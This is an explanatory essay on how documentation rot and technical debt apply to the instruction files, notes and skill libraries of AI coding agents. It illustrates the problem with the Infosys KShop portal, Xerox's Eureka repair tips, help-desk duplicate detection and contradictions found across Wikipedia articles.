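# Documentation rot, runbook drift and technical debt as precedents for the knowledge stores that AI agents keep

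## Technical debt, stale documentation and the written stores that agents keep

Documentation rot is the gradual loss of accuracy in a text whose subject keeps changing. For example, a team writes installation instructions for its software, then changes the software without updating them. Operations teams call the same problem runbook drift. A runbook lists the steps for operating a system or handling an incident, and after enough changes to the system, the steps no longer work. Software engineers use the broader term technical debt for the extra future work created by a shortcut or neglected upkeep, which grows until somebody fixes the underlying problem.

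These old problems have a new setting now that AI agents have begun to keep written stores of their own. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can search files, run commands, look at the results and choose its next step. Agents that write software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, load instructions from files, save notes on past work and reuse procedures that they or their users saved. These are all knowledge stores, which are written collections that people or agents keep for later use. Other examples are a company's document portal and a technician's file of repair tips.

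The stores that agents keep are young. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) traced 3,602 instruction files in open-source projects, and the median file had 67 days of observable history. That is too short to show what a store looks like after ten years of additions by people who have since left. Companies and software teams have maintained documentation and code for that long, and some have measured what happened.

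### What an agent writes down and how it gets it back

A model's context window is the text that it can take in at one time. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, every session starts with a fresh one, so whatever the agent should know about a project, beyond what it can work out from the code, has to come from a file. Three kinds of file do most of this work. Here is an invented specimen of each, for a small online shop:

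```
AGENTS.md                              (instruction file)
- Run the order tests with `pytest tests/orders`.
- Payment code lives in `src/billing/`.
- Store amounts of money as whole cents.
```

memory/staging.md                      (saved note)
12 May. The test database resets every Sunday night.
If Monday's tests find no orders, load the sample data first.

skills/issue-refund/SKILL.md           (saved procedure)
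name: issue-refund
description: Refund a customer through the payment provider.
1. Look up the payment number in the orders table.
2. Run `scripts/refund.py` with that number.
3. Check that the order's status is now "refunded".
```

A coding agent loads its instruction file at the start of every session, whether or not the file is relevant to the task. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, and most other tools look for AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex reads its copy once per run, before doing any work. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, point out that Claude Code gives the model the file's contents as instructions in a message, with a preamble telling it to follow them exactly. The code itself arrives later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions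 above tool output, because otherwise anyone could hijack an agent by hiding commands in a web page. As a side effect, a line about the code in the instruction file starts out with more authority than the code. Anthropic describes the file more mildly, as context rather than enforced configuration, and does not promise strict compliance.

Claude Code retrieves saved notes in two steps. In every session, it loads the first 200 lines of an index file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. The notes themselves are in separate files, which the agent opens when it needs them. In the shop's case, the agent would always see an index line such as "test database: weekly reset", but would see the advice about sample data only after opening the file that contains it. Once a Codex session has been idle for a while, Codex condenses the useful parts in the background into memory files for later sessions.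 *Memories*, OpenAI's guide to this feature, advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md.

A saved procedure, or skill, is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, and a collection of skills is a skill library. According to the documentation of Agent Skills, an open format that began at Anthropic, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, reads the full text when a task matches the description, and then follows the steps. It may run a script such as `refund.py` without reading it, as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) notes. A faulty skill can therefore go unused for months until somebody needs a refund, whereas the model reads a faulty line in an instruction file every day.

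### Who writes the stores

Agents often write the first draft of an instruction file. Claude Code and Codex both have a command, `/init`, that makes the agent inspect the repository (the project's code and its history of changes) and draft the file. People then revise it, or ask the agent to. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, took a census of 22,854 popular repositories on the hosting site GitHub and looked for the signatures that coding agents leave on recorded changes. Of the projects with instruction files, 17.7% had created them in a change signed by an agent, and 41.7% had at least one such change in the files' history. The true shares are higher because some tools do not sign by default. A signature also does not show which sentences the agent wrote. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, drawn from different projects, about a quarter of the files first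 appeared with a visible trace of an agent.

Agents write a larger share of the other stores. They write the saved notes themselves, though users can open and edit the files. Skills can come from people or agents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills that human experts write from skills that agents distil from records of their past runs, and describes the second route as more heavily studied. Anthropic recommends a middle option, in which a user working on a task with Claude asks it to record in a skill what worked and which mistakes were common.

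Most of the evidence so far concerns instruction files that people and agents edit together, probably in part because anyone can download thousands of them from public repositories, whereas Claude Code and Codex keep their notes on the user's own machine. Researchers cannot tell from these public files whether a store that only an agent maintains might decay faster, because no colleague reads it, or more slowly, because the agent does not get bored with upkeep.

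### Debt, interest and software that has to keep changing

Cunningham (1992) introduced the debt metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short experience report on a program for managers of short-term securities. A small team had grown the program from a working prototype and had rewritten it, section by section, many times. Cunningham observed that customers may be perfectly happy with immature code, but too much of it makes a program that nobody can master. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds up development if the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute that programmers spend on the not-quite-right code counts as interest, and he thought the debt could bring whole engineering organisations to a standstill. He compared the traditional alternative, designing everything before writing any code, to paying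 in full up front.

Later writers introduced the terms "technical debt" and "principal", neither of which occurs in Cunningham's report, and broadened the idea. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, extends it beyond first-time code, and engineers now also speak of debts specific to machine learning systems. The principal is usually defined as the effort needed to do the neglected work, and the interest as the extra effort that everyone spends until it is done.

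A stale line of documentation fits this scheme rather well. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from pyflow, a program analysis tool. Its AGENTS.md listed `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. Those tests moved to another folder in July 2026, and the maintainers then edited the file twice without changing the line. The researchers planted a small bug and had the same agent fix it with the stale line, with a corrected line, and with no line at all. All three runs fixed the bug, but checking the fix took one tool call with the corrected line, two with no line and three with the stale line.

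The principal is therefore a one-line edit, and the interest in that run was two tool calls. The agent did not repair the file, so the next session that needs the command will waste calls again. If *n* sessions reach the line and each wastes *c* calls, the total interest is *n* × *c* calls, while the edit remains a single line. Unlike interest on a bank loan, this does not compound, and sessions that never touch those tests waste nothing. It also differs from the debt Cunningham had in mind, which he took on deliberately to release earlier, because Pyflow's maintainers saved at most the minute that the edit would have taken.

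These problems matter mainly because software keeps changing, for reasons Lehman explained in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*. His laws grew out of a 1968 study of programming at IBM and concern programs that do a job in the real world. The first law is that people must keep adapting such a program for as long as they use it, or it becomes steadily less satisfactory ("less useful" in an earlier wording that Rickard reproduces in *Laws of Software Evolution*). This happens partly because people change how they work once they have the program, and partly because every program has built-in assumptions about its users and surroundings, fewer of which hold as time passes. Lehman's second law is that complexity rises unless somebody works to reduce it, and the hours that go into that work are not available for new features.

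Critics disliked the word "laws" from the beginning. The data came from about five systems, with about twenty data points at best, and some suspected that the pattern was specific to IBM or the 1970s. Lehman answered that he had never claimed to derive the laws statistically, and he admitted that strong intuition had influenced his choice of word. A weak version of the first law is enough for the argument about documentation. Documentation consists of assumptions about a program, so if the program must keep changing, the documentation must change too. Updating it takes time that could have gone into features.

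### Four ways for an entry to be bad

A stale entry, like the pyflow command, was true when its author wrote it but no longer is. Other entries are wrong from the start. Ghimire and Damian found files that described a planned folder layout that nobody built, and file names that seem to be invented. No later change to the code caused these errors, so a program that watches for changes will not find them, and somebody has to check each claim when it is added. Some lines can be read as either a description or an instruction. One project's file forbids any use of the interface library MUI and explains that the team is removing it. This is sensible as an instruction for new code, but it will mislead an agent that takes it as a description of the existing code.

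*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of duplication, in which an instruction file repeats formatting rules that a linter (a program that checks code style automatically) already enforces. Even an accurate copy takes up room in the context window, and any change to the rule has to be made in two places.

When a project keeps agent instructions in two files and someone edits only one, the files can contradict each other. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam et al., 2026) gives the example of Dawarich, a popular application for recording one's location history. Its AGENTS.md prescribes Prettier for checking the format of JavaScript code, while its CLAUDE.md prescribes Biome. The difference may be deliberate, and nothing in the two lines shows which is current. Most agents would not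 notice the difference. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code ignores that file by default if it finds a CLAUDE.md, so two developers using different agents could reformat each other's work without either agent seeing both instructions. Anthropic warns that if Claude does receive both, it may pick one arbitrarily.

### Why mistakes in text outlast mistakes in code

Suppose that a developer at the invented shop renames `refund.py` and forgets a piece of code that calls it. In many languages the compiler, which translates the code into a runnable program, stops with an error. Otherwise a test fails, usually within minutes, because most teams run their tests automatically after every change. The second step of the written refund procedure also contains the old name, but nothing flags the error until an agent tries to issue a refund. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software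 Development*, attribute this problem to the fact that machines run the code continuously, whereas people update the text by hand, when they happen to think of it and often incompletely.

Even a reader who runs into the error may leave no sign of it. A developer who finds a dead path searches for the right one and carries on. In the pyflow run, the agent had trimmed the test command's output to its last few lines, so the system reported success even though no tests had run. Companies that make agents have stale documentation too. Xu and Wu found that for 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

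Code and documentation differ only in degree in how well they can be checked mechanically. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, and many of the outdated assumptions that worried Lehman are in code that compiles. Some text can also be checked mechanically. A consistency checker, a program that compares claims in a text with the system they describe, can quickly establish whether `src/billing/` exists. "Store amounts of money as whole cents" is harder to check, and the program cannot check a team's unwritten reasons for the rule.

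Treude and Baltes call the decay of instruction files "context rot", but most writers use that term for a model's tendency to do worse as its input grows longer, which can happen even when everything in the input is true. The cases that follow concern only files going out of date, which "drift" describes without the ambiguity.

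## Infosys: what happened when employees were paid to add documents

In 2001 Infosys, a software services company based in Bangalore, began paying its employees to add documents to a company-wide portal. They added more than 2,400 items in the first year, and the people who ran the portal started to worry that it was getting harder to use. Garud and Kumaraswamy (2005), in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles in the Management of Knowledge*, followed the company's efforts for three years from the summer of 2000. They held 56 interviews with employees at different levels and read internal reports and staff surveys, and a member of their team spent 45 days at the company.

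### A portal that few people used

Infosys had been collecting its employees' know-how since 1992, when it asked them to write short accounts of what they had learned at work, on subjects from software to living abroad, and passed these around on paper. Later it moved them to an intranet, alongside bulletin boards and the files of individual teams. Even so, according to Mehta, Oswald and Mehta (2006), in *Infosys Technologies*, an engineer stuck on a problem in Boston might have no idea that somebody in Bangalore had already solved it. (Theirs is a teaching case, which they wrote for classroom discussion and not as a source of data, so its details serve better as illustration than as evidence.)

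Late in 1999 the company set up a central knowledge management group, which then launched the new portal, KShop, on just five PCs. Mehta and colleagues describe a filing system with 1,100 subjects arranged in a four-level tree. For example, a document on the Wireless Application Protocol, an early standard for mobile internet, belonged under technology, then mobile technologies, then protocols. The central group looked after the software and left the content to communities of specialists. To draw people back, the portal displayed stock market trends and live football scores.

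Few employees used it. Garud and Kumaraswamy give no figures for this period, but they report that people who needed help kept asking each other. An associate vice president told the researchers that a question posted online could bring several replies within five or ten minutes. A colleague who replies can also mention that the advice is out of date or wrong for a particular client, but someone reading a stored document has to work that out alone. Project teams continued to build local collections.

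### Paying for contributions

In the first quarter of 2001, the knowledge management group introduced "knowledge currency units". Employees earned them by contributing to KShop or reviewing others' contributions, and could exchange them for money or prizes. A scoreboard on the portal showed everyone's running total.

Within a year employees had added over 2,400 project proposals, case studies, pieces of reusable code and other items. Nearly 20% of the workforce had contributed at least one, and the group had handed out more than 130,000 units. In an admiring profile of the company, Garud, Kumaraswamy and Malhotra put the workforce at 10,000, so roughly 2,000 people would have contributed, averaging little more than one item each. The company as a whole added about ten items per working day, which a few full-time editors could probably have kept up with.

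In the same profile, a member of the knowledge management group calls the number of units, by then over 160,000, a clear indicator of increasing knowledge sharing. But that number measures how much the company had paid out, and it would have risen just as quickly if employees had uploaded worthless documents and approved each other's. Garud and colleagues also report more than a thousand downloads a day, which is better evidence that people wanted the material. However, employees could earn units for using documents too, and the count includes downloads that turned out to be useless.

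### How more documents made the portal worse

The group soon began to wonder whether the scheme had worked too well. Volunteer reviewers were supposed to check each contribution for quality and relevance before it went online, but contributions now arrived faster than they could read them. Too few people volunteered to review, even though reviewing also earned units. Garud and Kumaraswamy do not explain why. A plausible reason is that reviewing a proposal takes fresh work and knowledge of the subject, whereas anyone can upload one already written for a client.

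As a result, items of uncertain quality started to appear on KShop. Readers could not rely on colleagues' ratings to identify them, because questionable items were getting high ratings too. One manager said that "some people are gaming the system". The manager also said that certain groups shared out of habit, did not care about the incentives, and contributed at least as much as the rest of the company combined. If that is right, a good part of what the company paid for came from people who would have contributed anyway, and much of the rest came from people with little interest in sharing except for the reward.

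Searching then took more time. A member of the knowledge management team described somebody who searches the portal, gets three documents, spends two or three days reading them and finds that none is useful. Some projects at Infosys lasted only six weeks, so three days was a tenth of the working time. After an experience like that, it is reasonable to do the work from scratch or ask a friend, and some employees told the team informally that they found this faster. A project manager said that useful material was staying in local collections and never reaching KShop. If the teams with the best material keep it to themselves, the average item on the portal gets worse, the next search is more likely to fail, and more people give up on the portal.

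The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this chain. The surge in contributions was counted, and people in a position to know reported the shortage of reviewers and the inflated ratings. The claim that people stopped searching rests on informal remarks. The retreat to local collections was a "growing impression", and the paper's diagram of the circle lists it only as potential. The paper is equally tentative about another worry, that employees who had once helped each other for free would begin to expect payment. Nobody seems to have timed any searches or sampled documents to see how many were any good.

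An accurate proposal can still be no help to a team with a different client, and the reader discovers this only after reading it. A consistency checker would have found nothing wrong with such a proposal. A knowledge store can therefore lose much of its value without any entry becoming false, and stale entries played little part in what happened at Infosys.

### What changed in April 2002

In April 2002 the group rewrote the scheme to put recognition ahead of money, and made units harder to cash in. It devised a new score that gave weight to ratings from people who had used a document, and began to require tangible proof from anyone who gave a high rating. It also greatly reduced the units for reviewing, even though reviewers were scarce, presumably because it had concluded that paying for each review led to quick and generous ones.

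Other changes aimed to produce documents as a by-product of ordinary work. The group redesigned project forms so that software could extract reusable material from them, and added a tool to KShop that logged each project's details and results. One volunteer in every project team became responsible for getting the team to write up what it had learned and share it with the rest of the company.

Over the next two quarters, the number of new contributors per quarter fell by nearly 37% and the number of new items by about 26%. The number of new items then stabilised and began to grow again, more slowly than before. Users reported that searching took less effort and that the documents were significantly better.

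Garud and Kumaraswamy conclude that people who had contributed only for the money cut back. The figures fit this, since the number of items fell by less than the number of new contributors, as it would if regular contributors carried on. The figures would also fit if employees had spent the first year uploading a backlog of old proposals and code, which was running out by 2002. Users' reports of better documents favour Garud and Kumaraswamy's explanation, but these are impressions. Infosys was also changing rewards, ratings, forms and job roles at around the same time, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped.

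The portal also remained costly to run. *Infosys Technologies* (Mehta, Oswald and Mehta, 2007), a later version of the teaching case, reports that the board began to question the spending after 2004 because the company had no metrics showing what the programme achieved. *What Cost Knowledge Management?*, an analysis of Infosys's experience, concludes that such programmes can yield worthwhile returns over a long period but need continuous modification and maintenance, often at substantial cost.

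One company's history can show that a sequence of events is possible and suggest how each led to the next. At Infosys, use of the portal was low before the payments began. Contributions then rose sharply, and they dropped when the company reduced the payments. The payments almost certainly had something to do with this. But Infosys was also growing by at least 30% a year, and there is no company with the same growth and portal but no payments to compare it with. The researchers had a long association with Infosys, and its knowledge management staff commented on the findings as the work progressed. The study can't be used to estimate how often paid contributions ruin a portal, or how much worse KShop got.

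### When using stored documents lost the sale

Garud and Kumaraswamy explain the trouble at KShop by arguing that attention is the scarce resource, not information. They take this point from Hansen and Haas's 2001 article on competition for readers' attention inside a management consulting company. Each new document, even a good one, competes for the same limited reading time. Hansen and Haas later drew on that article to argue that scarcity and plenty both take up people's time. Where a database holds little on a subject, people wade through irrelevant documents, and where it holds a lot, they scan relevant ones for the parts that are good enough to use.

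The Infosys study has no data on whether all this reading improves the work. Haas and Hansen (2005) tested this in *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance* at a consulting firm they call Centra, which had more than 10,000 consultants in the United States. Its sales teams prepared proposals to win contracts from clients, and could download analyses, presentations and price schedules from the firm's databases or ask colleagues outside the team for advice. Each proposal ended in a signed letter of intent or a refusal, which gives an unusually clear measure of success.

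The researchers surveyed the leaders of 259 randomly chosen bids and got usable answers on 182, of which Centra had won 112 and lost 70. The leaders rated on a seven-point scale how heavily their team had consulted stored documents, and reported how many hours of help it had received from colleagues. Centra won 84% of the 80 bids in which it had no competitors, but only 44% of the other 102. The main analysis covers the 96 competitive bids with complete enough data. It estimates how the odds of winning varied with document use, after adjusting for factors such as the leader's sales experience, the size of the team and Centra's general expertise in the area.

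Teams that used more documents were more likely to lose, although Haas and Hansen had predicted that documents would help. In the simplest version of the analysis, the coefficient for document use is −1.40 per standard deviation (about 1.35 points on the seven-point scale), which multiplies the odds of winning by *e*^−1.40, or roughly a quarter. A team with an even chance of winning would drop to about 20%. That estimate is imprecise because there were so few bids, and the range within one standard error is about 10% to 36%. Hours of advice from colleagues made no significant difference overall.

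Documents did more harm to experienced teams, who presumably knew most of what they contained, and to teams with many competitors. Advice from colleagues also hurt experienced teams, but it helped when there were many rivals, perhaps because a colleague can tailor advice to the client, while a general-purpose document makes a proposal look like everyone else's. In the four combinations of experience and competition that Haas and Hansen plot, documents improve a team's chances only when the team is inexperienced and competition is weak. However, they set weak competition at 1.5 standard deviations below the average, which by their own figures (a mean of 2.89 competitors and a standard deviation of 2.00) is an impossible number of competitors, just below zero. With one competitor, the minimum for a competitive bid, documents still help, but only teams whose experience is at least half a standard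 deviation below average.

These finer results deserve some caution because they come from a model that fits 18 variables to 96 bids. The general direction is more solid, though it may not be entirely causal. A team with a weak idea or an unfamiliar kind of client might search the databases harder and lose for reasons unrelated to the documents. The researchers adjusted for several such reasons, but they could not randomly assign teams to read more or less. They also worried that leaders who had lost would blame the documents. Leaders of the 20 bids still undecided at the time of the survey gave similar answers to the rest, which is reassuring, though 20 is a small sample.

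Haas and Hansen suggest that documents hurt because they took time away from original work and because teams relied on earlier material that was out of date or poorly suited to the client. They did not measure how old or accurate the documents were, so they could not determine how much of the harm came from stale entries.

Centra's consultants may have had a reason to keep reading anyway. Infosys had rewarded people for writing, but Centra's performance reviews considered how much consultants used the firm's stored knowledge, and team leaders routinely asked whether they had checked the databases. Coding agents also have no choice about reading their instruction files.

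### When writing outruns review

The trouble at KShop can arise in any store that receives entries faster than reviewers can check them, even if nobody is paid to contribute. If people add *a* entries a month and reviewers can check only *r* of them, either a queue grows by *a* − *r* entries a month or the maintainers let the excess in unchecked. In the second case, the unchecked share of new material is 1 − *r*/*a*. KShop took in about 200 items a month. Garud and Kumaraswamy do not say how many its reviewers could handle, but if it was 50, three quarters of the new items would have gone in without a proper check.

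Entries also need checking after they arrive, because they can go stale. If each entry needs a recheck every *T* months, reviewers who can check *r* entries a month can keep at most *r* × *T* entries current, and only if they check no new ones. With 50 checks a month and a yearly recheck, the limit is 600 entries. Rechecking just KShop's first-year intake once a year would take 200 checks a month for as long as the company kept the documents.

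More reviewers can check more documents, and some organizations recruit them from the people who use the store, as Xerox did when technicians reviewed each other's repair tips. However, the generous ratings at Infosys suggest that a review can be quick and worthless, so paying for more reviews may not add much checking. The remaining option is to slow down the writing, which is roughly what Infosys did in 2002.

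Agents can add material faster than people can review it, even without a reward scheme. An agent can write a note or add a line to an instruction file in seconds, and these files tend to grow, but the developer who is supposed to check the additions reads no faster than before. In general, a store degrades when writing is rewarded or easy and the capacity to review stays fixed.

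## Duplicate and contradictory entries in Xerox's repair tips and in Wikipedia

In the 1990s Xerox set up a knowledge store that avoided much of what went wrong at Infosys. Photocopier technicians wrote entries for each other, respected colleagues checked them before they went in, and authors received public credit, which Xerox had found to work better than money. The store still filled up with duplicate entries. A reviewer can confirm that a repair tip works without noticing that it is already in the collection.

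### Eureka's repair tips

The store, Eureka, began as a plan for an expert system, a program that reasons from rules that specialists supply. It was going to run on technicians' laptops and help them diagnose faults. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, recall that the plan changed after researchers watched technicians at work. The technicians could handle the faults in the manual but needed help when no standard solution seemed to apply. In those cases they often invented a fix and told their workgroup about it. The researchers decided that the technicians could be the expert system, and Eureka launched in 1994 as a place for them to share their fixes.

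*Lessons Learned* (2014) describes the tips as stories in four parts: a symptom, its cause, a test and an action. Technicians could write them offline on their laptops and submit them in their own language. Expert technicians then vetted the tips and edited them for clarity and generality. Whalen and Bobrow think it was crucial for trust that these experts were the writers' peers rather than distant headquarters staff. According to KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, an undated award article in the trade press, accepted tips went into the collection in English with the names of the author and the validator. Each tip also acquired a success rate as technicians used it.

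When KMWorld's article appeared, Eureka held more than 35,000 solutions, had over 14,000 users and was gaining more than 400 tips a month. In Brazil, technicians were about to replace a customer's $40,000 colour copier when they found a Canadian tip that suggested replacing a 90-cent connector, which fixed the machine. Xerox estimated that Eureka would solve 150,000 problems that year. Its technicians made about a million service calls a month, so that would be roughly one call in eighty.

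Whalen and Bobrow estimate that Eureka saved more than $100 million in service costs over a dozen years. That averages about $8 million a year, or $55 for each of 150,000 problems, which is believable if a tip sometimes avoids the need for a part or a second visit. But both of them helped to build the system. KMWorld reports that Xerox France, which tested Eureka first, lowered its parts usage and labour costs by more than 5%, but it gives no estimate of how they would have changed without Eureka.

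### How correct tips become duplicates

One of Xerox's guiding principles was that nobody should create the same solution twice. But technicians told the company's researchers that redundant entries made the collection of repair tips significantly harder to use. The researchers wrote about this in "Resolving Redundancy: A Recurring Problem in a Lessons Learned System", which appeared in AAAI's collection of workshop papers, *Intelligent Lessons Learned Systems*.

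This could easily happen when thousands of authors write about the same few models of copier. Suppose two technicians run into the same fault in the same month, and each writes a tip before the other's has arrived. One starts with the customer's complaint and the other with the broken part, so a search for the words of one tip may miss the other. Their fixes may also differ. If one technician bends a bracket back into place and the other replaces it, both copiers work again and both tips pass review. If somebody later discovers that the bent bracket fails again after a few months, they may correct only the tip they happened to find, leaving the old fix in its duplicates.

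Checking for duplicates also gets harder as a store grows, because a reviewer has to know every other tip. Checking each of Eureka's 35,000 solutions against all the others would take more than 600 million comparisons. Judging whether a tip works requires knowing the machine, so it does not get harder as tips are added.

Here are two invented tips that such a comparison might turn up. (The fuser is the part of a copier that melts the toner onto the paper.)

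```
Tip A
Symptom: Toner smudges on thick card.
Cause:   The toner is not melting fully.
Test:    Rub a fresh copy with a finger.
Action:  Raise the fuser temperature one step.

Tip B
Symptom: Toner smudges in an unheated room.
Cause:   The toner is not melting fully.
Test:    Rub a fresh copy with a finger.
Action:  Raise the fuser temperature one step.
```

### Comparing what the tips mean

In *Making Ontologies Work For Resolving Redundancies Across Documents*, Everett, Bobrow and colleagues (2002) set out to turn different ways of expressing the same idea into one normalised representation that a program can compare with others. An ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they are related, supplies the background knowledge. For example, it could record what a fuser does, so that the program can connect "the fuser runs too cool" with "the toner is not melting".

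Logic provides exact definitions of what the program should look for. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two tips are duplicates if each entails the other. If only one entails the other, it covers everything in the other tip and more. Two tips contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Tips A and B are not duplicates, because advice about thick card implies nothing about cold rooms. A tip that recommended more heat for all smudges would entail both.

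The hard part is translating English into the representation, because people often mention things without asserting them. A tip about cleaning a sensor to prevent a jam doesn't say that a jam happened, so a program that records one has misread the tip. Five of the eight people who wrote the 2002 article worked on this problem the following year. In *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues describe a representation that assigns statements to different contexts, so that the program can distinguish what a text asserts from what it only mentions.

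*Computing textual inferences*, a summary of a talk about a later system of this kind, gives some test cases. The program should conclude from "The diplomat does not know that the president failed to destroy the evidence" that the president did not destroy it, because "does not know that" presupposes that what follows is true. Given "No one stayed throughout the concert," the program should answer "unknown" if asked whether anybody stayed for the whole first part. A program that only matched words would have trouble with both.

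By 2007 the group had a system that could do such comparisons from start to finish. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes the system's entry in a public competition, where the task was to decide whether one text follows from another. Cleaning up a collection of 35,000 tips would be much harder, and the tips presumably contain more abbreviations and part numbers than the average competition text. It is unclear whether Xerox's technicians ever got a working tool out of this research.

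### Comparing the words instead

It takes less work to count the words that entries share, without interpreting their meaning. *Redundancy Detection in Semistructured Case Bases* (Racine and Yang, 2001) describes a program that did this for company help desks. Help-desk staff used case-based reasoning systems, which look up past problems similar to a new one and suggest the solution that worked before. One of the collections came from Rogers Cablesystems' call centre in Vancouver and covered cable television faults.

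The program first throws out common words such as "the". It then replaces synonyms with a standard term and strips word endings, so that "hook", "hooked" and "hooking" all count as one word. It picks as keywords the remaining words that appear often in a few entries and rarely in the others. If two entries share more than a set proportion of their keywords, 80% by default, the program compares their full texts. It cuts each text into three-letter sequences and counts how many they have in common, which makes it tolerant of typing errors ("cable" and "cabel" still share "cab"). It shows any pair that passes both checks to a person, who decides what to do.

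Suppose this program picks six keywords or phrases from tip A: smudge, thick card, melt, rub, fuser and temperature. Tip B has the same list, except with "unheated room" in place of "thick card". The tips share five out of six, or 83%, so they pass the first check, and because the rest of their text is identical, they would very likely pass the second. The program treats the condition like any other keyword. It would be just as likely to flag a tip that contradicted tip A by recommending a lower temperature.

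Racine and Yang tested the program by having five people type in 210 cable television cases, about half of them redundant. It caught 97 of the 103 redundant cases and raised 20 false alarms on the other 107. These are good results, but a real store would probably receive a smaller share of duplicates. If one in twenty of Eureka's 400 monthly tips was a duplicate, a program with the same error rates would catch about 19 of the 20 and raise about 71 false alarms. Reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms, though 90 flagged pairs a month might be manageable. The error rates might well be worse at Xerox, because all of the test cases came from one source and Racine and Yang did not know how the program would do on cases that different people wrote at different times.

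Some maintainers use a program to delete redundant entries. *A Case Study of Maintenance of a Commercially Fielded Case-Based Reasoning System* (Watson, 2001) describes a collection of cases for engineers who specify heating and air conditioning. It grew quickly and filled up with redundant cases, which a simple algorithm identified and removed. Obsolete cases were also a problem, which Watson could only partly fix. A program that looks for duplicates will not flag an obsolete case unless it resembles another one.

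### What a merge can lose

Racine and Yang wanted a person to make the final decision, and tips A and B show why. If a maintainer takes them for duplicates and deletes B, no tip is left for a technician using ordinary paper in a cold warehouse. If the maintainer instead combines them into "Toner smudges: raise the fuser temperature", the new tip is wrong even though both originals were correct. It also applies to ordinary paper in a warm office, which neither author had in mind, and where the cause may be a worn roller that more heat will not fix.

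A careful maintainer would write "on thick card or in an unheated room", which keeps all the advice, but combining the success rates can mislead. Say tip A had worked 18 times out of 20 and tip B 4 times out of 10. The merged tip would show 22 out of 30, or 73%, and a technician in a cold room couldn't tell that the rate for their situation was 40%. The maintainer also has to decide whose name to put on the merged tip, which matters if people contribute for the sake of reputation.

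Deleting the less complete of two entries is risky for a similar reason. Under Racine and Yang's rule, one case makes another redundant if it covers all of the other's problem keywords and its solution needs no additional steps. The rule works if each keyword is a separate problem, such as a black screen or missing sound. But in "smudges, thick card", the second keyword limits the first. If tip A and a general tip about smudges had the same solution, the rule would mark the general tip as redundant, although it covers more situations. Racine and Yang knew that an extra condition might be valuable, especially to a novice, and that the case that seems to make another redundant might be incorrect or outdated. Their program therefore displays both cases and highlights the difference.

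The same thing can happen without any duplicates. Eureka's experts edited tips for generality, and an easy way to make a tip more general is to remove a condition. A field expert often knows which conditions matter, but software that merges similar procedures in an agent's skill library has to infer this from the text.

### Wikipedia's upkeep

Wikipedia lacks Eureka's designated reviewers and narrow subject, and its editors mostly review changes only after they go live. These editors have developed several tools for dealing with duplicates and contradictions.

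When two Wikipedia articles cover the same subject, an editor can propose a merge and other editors can object. If the merge goes ahead, someone moves the useful text into one article and turns the other into a redirect, a page that sends readers to the surviving article. The old text stays in the page history, so anyone who notices that the merge lost an important condition can restore it. Redirects also prevent duplicates, because someone who looks up a subject under another name or spelling, intending to write about it, lands on the existing article.

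Wikipedia editors put warning tags on articles with problems they cannot fix on the spot. A tag displays a notice, for example that the article seems to contradict another one, and adds the article to a list of pages that need attention. Readers see the warning immediately, even if the repair takes years. Bots, programs that edit pages, do routine work such as adding dates to tags and repairing redirects that lead to other redirects.

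All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem. Two articles about the same person are fairly easy to spot because their titles are usually similar. Contradictions between sentences in different articles are much harder to notice. For instance, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer described his colleague Lúcio Costa as 29 years old in 1936. Costa's own article gave his birth date as February 1902, which would have made him 34, but an editor would have to read both articles and calculate his age to find the conflict.

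### Looking for contradictions with a language model

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that looks for such cases. It starts from a short claim, such as Costa's age in 1936, and searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that conflicts with it. CLAIRE is an agent, so it can use the results of one search to choose the next. It can also check whether two people with similar names are the same person, and have a language model explain a technical term. It then scores how likely it is that something contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1, and presents the evidence to a person.

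To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers drew 700 claims at random from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44, and the researchers confirmed 23 of those by hand, or 3.3% of the sample. They call this a lower bound because CLAIRE will have missed some. The sample is small, so the 99% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6% to 5.0%, or between 38 million and 122 million claims across the whole encyclopedia. The researchers also report rates by subject, including 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics, but 23 confirmed cases are too few to break down this way. Oddly, mathematics is one of their examples of a low rate, yet it is above the overall rate.

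These contradictions affect anyone who looks up only one passage. Semnani and colleagues examined claims that annotators had labelled as supported by Wikipedia in FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checking programs. In 7.3% of cases, another article contradicted the claim, so the annotators could have reached the opposite verdict by opening a different page.

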